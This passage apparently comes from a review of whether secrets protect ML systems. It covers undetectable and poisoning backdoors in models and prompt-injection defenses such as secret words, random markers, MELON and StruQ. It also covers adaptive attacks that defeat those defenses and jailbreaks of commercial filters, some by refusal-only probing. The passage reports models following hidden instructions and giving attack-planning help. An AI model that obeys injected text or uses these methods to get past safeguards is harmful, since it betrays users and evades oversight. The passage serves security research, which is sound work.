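An attacker who could change any number of bits would defeat this construction by replacing the keys. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework that doesn't limit how many bits the attacker can change, and proved that every learning task has at least one of three things: a defense, an attack that fools all efficient defenders, or a watermark, which lets the trainer of a model prove ownership. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) developed the framework further.

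The defender trains a model $f$ and publishes it, along with a rule $R$ for flagging suspicious inputs. The rule also depends on a private string, which the defender keeps. This is Kerckhoffs's division between a public method and a secret key. The attacker studies $f$ and $R$ and then submits any input at all. Both sides have limited computing resources, measured by the number of elementary operations in a circuit. The two central definitions are as follows:

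- An adversarial defense publishes a model with a low error rate on natural inputs. For every attacker within the limit, either the model answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly, or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.
- A transferable attack produces inputs without seeing any model. Every defender within the limit often answers them wrongly and flags them about as often as natural inputs.

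A transferable attack in this sense must succeed against every defender, whereas an ordinary transfer attack may work on one target and fail on another. Ruling out transferable attacks does not guarantee that a defense exists. It means that every attacker loses to some defender, but different attackers may lose to different defenders, and a defense has to beat every attacker.

Gluch and colleagues proved that every classification task learnable with slightly fewer than $\sqrt{S}$ operations has either an attack that beats every smaller defender or a defense that beats every smaller attacker. The winning attack or defense uses about $S$ operations, and the opponents it beats use about $\sqrt{S}$. For example, if $S$ is a trillion, the opponents use about a million operations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

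The proof models attackers and defenders as players in a game, much as MTDeep did for a pool of models. Each small attacker plays against each small defender, and the defender scores points for correct answers and for distinguishing attacks from natural inputs. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from about $\sqrt{S}$ circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}$, which together need about $S$ operations. If the game favors the attackers, their strategy is a transferable attack.

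If it favors the defenders, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and uses the mixture to check it. A private coin toss decides whether to flag inputs that the checker marks as suspicious or inputs that the checker labels differently from the published classifier. The second check works because each input has only one correct label, so if two labels differ, at least one is wrong. The private string records the coin toss and the checker's random choices, so the attacker can't tailor an input to them.

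The guarantees are numerically weak. At one setting, the attack makes every small defender wrong at least 21 percent of the time, while the flag rates for natural inputs and the attacker's inputs differ by less than 2 percentage points. The corresponding defense either answers fewer than 54 percent of the attacker's inputs wrongly or flags them at a rate that differs by at least 0.1 percentage points from the rate for natural inputs. The theorem covers two-class tasks, where a coin toss is wrong only half the time. If the rule flagged about half of all natural inputs, a defender would need around a million inputs to detect a 0.1-point difference reliably. Another setting lowers the 54 percent to 25 percent but reduces the guaranteed difference in flag rates to 0.005 points.

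The attacker in this game also gets no feedback on which inputs the rule flags. Naor and Yogev's attacker sees the answer to every query, and such answers were enough for Carlini to recover AI-Guardian's mask. A defense in the newer framework might leak its private string through repeated use.

Two examples show how much a secret can matter. In the first, a natural input consists of a public encryption key, a readable bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, so a model can classify natural inputs by returning the readable bit. The attacker submits inputs in which the two bits are independent. A defender who can't break the encryption can't tell these inputs from natural ones and is wrong half the time. The decryption key would let the defender label every input correctly, but only because it reveals the labels.

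In the second example, inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 for every number at or above an unknown cutoff. Suppose the largest training example with label 0 is 480 and the smallest with label 1 is 495. The defender publishes a classifier with a cutoff of 481 and flags everything from 481 to 494, the only numbers the classifier could get wrong. This defense works against attackers of any size because it flags every possible error. Formally, the training sample is the defender's private string, but the defense works even if the attacker knows the sample.

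### Computing after the input arrives

Gluch and colleagues also studied active defenses, which do more computing after receiving the attacker's input. They proved that such a defense can beat every published model with the same training budget, but only for generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers.

One of their tasks uses signatures that can be obtained only from samples of the task's data. A question at level $\ell$ includes a proof that someone knows $\ell$ different signatures, without revealing them. A valid answer must prove knowledge of more signatures, at least $\ell+\sqrt{\ell}$. Natural questions nearly always have low levels, and half of them are encrypted, which hides the level.

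A published model can contain only a limited number of proofs. An attacker submits a question, submits the model's answer as the next question, and continues to higher levels until the model fails. The attacker then encrypts a question at that level so that it looks natural.

Suppose an active defender has kept 250,000 signatures from training, and the attacker can draw at most 250,000 samples. The attacker can then pose questions only up to level 250,000, where a valid answer needs 250,500 signatures. The defender collects the missing 500 from fresh samples after the question arrives. Secrecy matters here because an attacker who stole the defender's signatures could combine them with 250,000 others and pose questions at about level 500,000, far too high for the defender to answer. In a second task, based on a long calculation that nobody can speed up much, the active defense doesn't use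 its private string, and its only advantage is that it computes last.

These proofs assume several advanced cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data and short proofs that are easy to check. The questions consist of signatures, proofs and ciphertexts, which have little in common with photographs. The advantage also disappears for classifiers. Gluch and colleagues showed that any classification task with an active defense also has an ordinary one that needs about the same total computation. They cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the defenses that adapt to each input did better than a fixed defense, and all of them made classification take more computation. Randomized smoothing, whose guarantee needs no stored secret, partly counts as active because it can do its averaging after the input arrives.

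### When the attacker holds the key

Cryptography can also protect a key that an attacker has planted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver an accurate classifier with a backdoor, then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

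Their first construction uses signatures, like Garg and colleagues' construction, but for the opposite purpose. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature on the rest. A valid signature changes the decision. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the altered and original classifiers disagree, even with the classifier's full code. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help them find another. An expert who read the code might still notice the signature check.

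The second construction withstands even a complete inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer has random weights. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices, which are grids of points, and cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers. To activate the backdoor, the company adds the key to the input. The key is therefore a poor one by the standards of Carlini's 2019 guideline, because anyone who has an application before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one version from the other.

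Outsiders can't always rule out a backdoor by examining published weights, because a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from one that has none. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company followed the training algorithm. Randomized smoothing also works, but only if the backdoor's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. Further training may not help, since the company can build the signature-based backdoor to survive it.

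An attacker with less control over training can't hide a key as well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. Following Kerckhoffs, Kaneko assumed that everything about the training procedure is public except the secret rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. Training can install this rule only if the rule can be learned from labeled examples, and in that case a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure to reconstruct the trigger.

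Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position in the input, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded. When learning the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as the dishonest company described by Goldwasser and colleagues does. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to collect if triggers are rare.

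## Do secret markers and undisclosed filters protect language models?

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a language model will read while working for a user. The model may follow them instead of the user's request, for example by forwarding private messages to the attacker.

This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The attacker isn't limited by a perturbation budget and can write anything that fits. Some defenders respond by adding text that the attacker can't predict.

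### A hidden word that the model must repeat

Known-answer detection uses a second language model, the detector, to check a document before the main model acts on it:

1. Generate a random word, such as QXVTRLB.
2. Tell the detector to repeat the word and ignore the text that follows, and then give it the document.
3. If the detector repeats the word, accept the document. If it doesn't, assume that it followed an instruction hidden in the document, and reject the document.

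In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), this method did better than the other detectors tested but still missed some attacks. In *DataSentinel* (2025), Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore trained a detector to follow hidden instructions more readily, so that it would detect them more often. They assumed the attacker knew everything except the secret word. Across nine existing attacks, the detector missed at most 7 percent of the altered documents and almost never rejected a clean one.

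The secret word meets both conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret. The defender can easily generate a new one for every document, and nobody gains anything by learning an old one. Seven random capital letters allow about 8 billion words, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one in a single attempt.

But the attacker doesn't have to guess. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, point out that the word sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text. A detector that follows hidden instructions may also follow one that leads it to repeat the word, whatever the word is. Write $d$ for the chance that the detector follows the defender's instruction despite the hidden one, and $h$ for the chance that it follows the hidden one. Against such an attacker,

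$$\Pr[\text{attack missed}] = d + h.$$

Only $d$ matters against an ordinary attack. DataSentinel's training lowers $d$ by raising $h$, which doesn't help here. If the detector always follows one of the two instructions, $d + h = 1$ and every attack gets through.

In a test with 500 different words, the attack made the detector, DataSentinel, repeat the word 94 percent of the time. DataSentinel caught only 1 to 13 percent of the attacks for six of the seven kinds of hidden task tested. It caught 53.5 percent for the seventh, summarization, which its designers had used in training. Against these attacks, it did up to 88 percent worse than the untrained model it was built from.

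MELON, another defense, hides a task instead of a word. It runs the model once with the user's request and again with a harmless request to summarize the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, the material probably contains an instruction. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked MELON with and without knowledge of how it works (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent with it. Keeping the design secret would have reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

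### Random markers around untrusted text

Another approach is to show the model which text it shouldn't take instructions from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) describe several ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The simplest puts a marker before and after the untrusted text, and a stronger version puts one between all the words. They tested these methods on 1,000 documents containing simple attacks. With markers between the words, the attacks' success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent.

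An attacker who knows the marker can use it to make part of the document look like the developer's own instructions. Hines and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker has read the entire system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They suggest drawing a new marker at random for every request. If a marker consists of $k$ characters from a set of $N$, the attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it. For five characters from a set of 30, that is one chance in 24.3 million.

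A fresh marker is as easy to replace as the hidden word, but it isn't well hidden, since a model may disclose it. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) attacked a model by telling it to repeat its markers, and it did so every time. The leak does little harm, however, because the next request has a different marker.

Again, the attacker may not need the secret. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, studied a system that picks a marker at random from a list of $n$. If $p$ is the average chance that an attack works even with the wrong marker, its overall chance of success is

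$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,p.$$

With 100 markers and $p = 5$ percent, this comes to 5.95 percent. Adding more markers could not reduce it below 5 percent, because the remaining risk does not come from guessing.

Dorzhiev and Liu replaced the list with a fresh 96-bit marker for each request. One attack's success rate against a Llama model fell from 88 to 38 percent. Against a DeepSeek model it fell from 45 to 38 percent, which could be chance. The attack was a fixed text that apparently didn't try to imitate the markers, so even the larger improvement probably came from the new markers' appearance, not their secrecy. Google's researchers similarly found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that their version of the defense works mainly by breaking the attacker's phrases into pieces that the model is less likely to read as commands.

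*StruQ* (2024) describes a defense of the same name whose markers are public but use reserved symbols that a user can't produce. An attacker can't forge the boundary even after reading the code, which is all that a secret marker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues still got past StruQ in every case they tested. The model has to read the text inside the markers to do its job, and it may follow instructions it finds there.

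### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses, among them MELON and StruQ. Citing Kerckhoffs, they assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They used automated methods that improve an attack step by step, and held a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the twelve defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on eleven of them.

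| Defense | Method | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective text to the prompt | 96 to 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model to use reserved markers | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96 |
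| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71 |
| MELON | Hidden second request | 76, or 95 with full knowledge |

The twelfth defense, DataSentinel, failed in every case. The attack also made the main model perform the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without the defense.

The result for spotlighting may not apply to random markers. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, and according to *RAISED* (2026), AgentDojo's version always uses the same pair of quotation marks. Still, the failure of StruQ suggests a random marker would not have helped much. The tests of filters also gave the attacker an advantage, because the attacker saw each filter's confidence score.

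Newer models resist indirect prompt injection better, without relying on any secret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A more capable attacker can still find weaknesses. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (November 2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents attack models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three open-weight models withstood the attacks in only one scenario each. Google had turned off the additional protections that normally surround its models.

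The same experiments measured how much it helps to hide the target's written reasoning from the attacker. The table shows how many scenarios two targets withstood for 150 attempts.

| Target | Weaker attacker, reasoning visible | Weaker attacker, reasoning hidden | Stronger attacker, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92 | 100 | 87 |

Hiding the reasoning helped protect both targets, but replacing the attacking model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon more than canceled the gain. A defender who relies on this secret can therefore expect to lose its benefit as attackers get better models.

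Checks that run outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups, in which the attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets from its prompt. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such code doesn't follow instructions in the text it examines, so an attacker can't override it with a prompt. But checking answers can only prevent leaks, not actions such as an agent deleting a file.

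*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that also works outside the model. For harmful actions, a standard attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6 percent. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the researchers wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand.

### What companies disclose about their filters

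Companies also run filters alongside their models to block dangerous requests and answers. In an attack called a jailbreak, a user tries to get forbidden help from the model. The company usually keeps the filter's weights and confidence scores secret, so the user learns only whether the filter blocked a request.

Some companies publish much of their filters' design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It also describes two weaknesses in that system: a user could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer. Publishing the method is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, but the filter has no short key, and the weights that remain secret are slow to replace.

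OpenAI (2026) went further by publishing a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The card covers the architecture, training data, test results and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a handful of opaque classifiers. They argue that such information helps people use a classifier effectively and improve it. This practical argument for openness does not depend on whether secrecy stops attackers.

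Disclosure can also help attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one open-source filter caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the 20 after the attacker took its scoring table into account. The test was small, but it shows why a company might hesitate to publish how a weak filter works. The filter's initial detection rate also depended on the attacker's ignorance of the table.

A company's own success figures can be hard to interpret. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models because of a particular jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. The figure is for a known technique, and an attacker who adapts to the classifier might do much better.

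### Attackers who see only a refusal

Outside testers have got past such filters without seeing inside them. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. All four refused the investigators' first requests for help with violence and attacks on infrastructure, but in less than 12 hours per system, the investigators obtained information from each that the office judged usable for planning an attack. They could read the systems' answers, which gave them more information than refusals alone.

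In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a stricter case, in which an automated attack learned only whether the filter had blocked each request. In November 2025 they used the attack against the filters around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. People had previously spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's filter and found only one jailbreak that worked across all the test questions.

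| Filter | Queries | Cost | Average score of the answers obtained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5, or 68 with simple follow-up requests |
| OpenAI's, around GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6 |

The scores measure how much of the forbidden technical detail the answers contained, excluding empty answers. Without the attack, the score was zero with both filters. Like the Boundary Attack on image classifiers, the attack makes progress by testing inputs close to the filter's decision boundary. Each reply gives the attacker at most one bit of information, but the attacker can collect hundreds of thousands of replies for about a twentieth of a cent or less each.

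Hiding everything but the refusal made the attack conspicuous. If a filter blocked half of 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from such bans, and they recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. The attack also took months to develop, and people had to find a separate jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals.

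The researchers told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and withheld the attack texts, the code and some technical details to make misuse harder. To check that this would slow others down, they watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, and found that doing so took substantial further work. They published partly because skilled attackers are probably already exploring similar methods.
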